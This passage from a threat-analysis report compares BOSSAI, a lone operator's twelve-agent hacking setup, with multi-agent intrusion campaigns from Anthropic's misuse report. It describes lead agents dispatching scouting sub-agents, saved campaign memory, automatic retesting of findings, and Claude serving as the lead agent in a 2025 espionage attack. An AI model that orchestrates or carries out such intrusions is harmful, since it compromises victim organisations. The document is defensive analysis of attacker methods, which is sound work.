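Acronis cites Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) for comparison. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and three of its cases describe how agents shared work.

A Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its members included two undergraduates. A lead AI agent split the scouting and the work inside victims' networks among many sub-agents, which worked in parallel. The system saved target lists, passwords and progress so that a new session could start where the last one had stopped.

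The same group ran thirteen agents that downloaded material from public websites on a schedule, without supervision. Their standing job closely resembled BOSSAI's permanent roles, but all thirteen did much the same work.

In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal who had moved from attacking hotel booking platforms to attacking AI companies kept a file that set out the scope for each target. A workflow passed the work to scouting and attacking agents that ran in parallel. It then retested each finding and added it to a report only if the access worked. A step like this could have helped BOSSAI's operator, because it removes many false findings before a person reads them.

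The attacker most like the lone operator Acronis describes is a French-speaking hacktivist. In spring 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist used a framework to manage sub-agents that scouted websites before and after login, reviewed code, and vetted findings from different AI models. Using more than one model can expose mistakes that a single model would repeat.

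### The arrangements compared

| Case | Who assigns tasks | How results pass between agents | Who checks findings | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | The operator | The operator pastes them from one agent to another | Mostly the operator | Assigns work, reads reports and carries results |
| July 2026 attack on Taiwan | Mostly software, it seems | Each wave can use the results of earlier ones | Agents, to an unclear extent | Deploys and manages the agents, with any further role in dispute |
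| 2025 espionage campaign | Claude, acting as lead agent | Software pools results and keeps a record of progress | Claude tests weaknesses, and people validate its claims | Chooses targets and approves important steps |
| Changsha group | A lead agent | A saved memory of the campaign | Agents have to supply evidence, and the group tests new flaws in its own laboratory | Develops the system, uses its output and takes part in some intrusions |
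| Russian-speaking criminal | A workflow, within a scope set by the criminal | A shared report that grows as the work proceeds | The workflow tests findings again | Sets the scope and directs the campaign |
| French-speaking hacktivist | A framework that manages sub-agents | Not described | Sub-agents | Directs the agents |

People did some of the work in every case. Anthropic found that in its September cases, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning findings into money. The main difference is in the routine work between those decisions, which most of these attackers left to software.

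### What was unusual about BOSSAI

Of the six systems, only BOSSAI is known to have relied on a person to pass every result from one agent to another. This was not an advance, since attackers had automated the same job in 2025.

The fixed roles are more likely to be new. In the 2025 campaign, a lead agent created tasks as the attack required them, and the July sub-agents seem to have worked similarly. BOSSAI had a permanent set of agents, some of which only looked after servers and software. A permanent agent can keep the settings and notes its job needs, so the job doesn't have to be explained again each time. But it sits idle when there is no work of its kind, whereas a lead agent can start eight scanners for one wave and none for the next.

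However, other multi-agent attacks also had fixed roles. The Changsha group had thirteen collectors, and the hacktivist's sub-agents had distinct jobs. BOSSAI differs mainly in the range of its permanent jobs, from maintaining servers to attacking.

The other features were common by the time Acronis published. The Russian-speaking criminal ran an open-source penetration testing platform with its own agents, and several operations in Anthropic's September report used public frameworks such as PentAGI or software derived from them. Anthropic says the operating model of the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) also describes a financially motivated attacker who used an autonomous multi-agent framework.

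Novelty also depends on when the operator finished building the twelve-agent arrangement, which is unclear. If it was complete by April, it came before the July attack on Taiwan and may be older than the hacktivist's framework, but it would still be more recent than the 2025 campaign. The claim therefore holds only in the narrow sense that Acronis may have been the first to describe this particular combination of a lone operator, twelve standing roles and manual handovers.

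Acronis also says that BOSSAI attacked as fast as the groups in Anthropic's reports. Some of those groups completed a breach in two or three hours. The comparison is doubtful for any attack that needed more than one BOSSAI agent, because there were waits between agents.

### Success rates and single sources

The results of these attacks don't show which way of coordinating agents works best, because BOSSAI's success rate depends on which organisations count as targets. The hacktivist got inside a third of the tracked targets. BOSSAI's rate was about 40% excluding organisations that its agents only scanned or queued, and 5% or less including them.

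The attacks also differed in their models and targets. All of Anthropic's cases involved Claude, whereas BOSSAI's attacking agents ran mostly on weaker, altered models. If BOSSAI had used a lead agent, its models might have coordinated the work badly. The 2025 group might still have broken into the same few organisations, only later, if it had passed on every result by hand. More automation does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious compromises in its September report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

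Each case also rests largely on one company's account. Taiwan's ministry confirmed that the July attack happened and involved AI agents, but most of what is known about the waves and sub-agents comes from Dream. Anthropic sees only what attackers do with Claude, and it chose its September cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found. An attacker who copies text by hand between two chat windows would probably not be chosen. Handovers like BOSSAI's may therefore be common among attackers nobody has written about.
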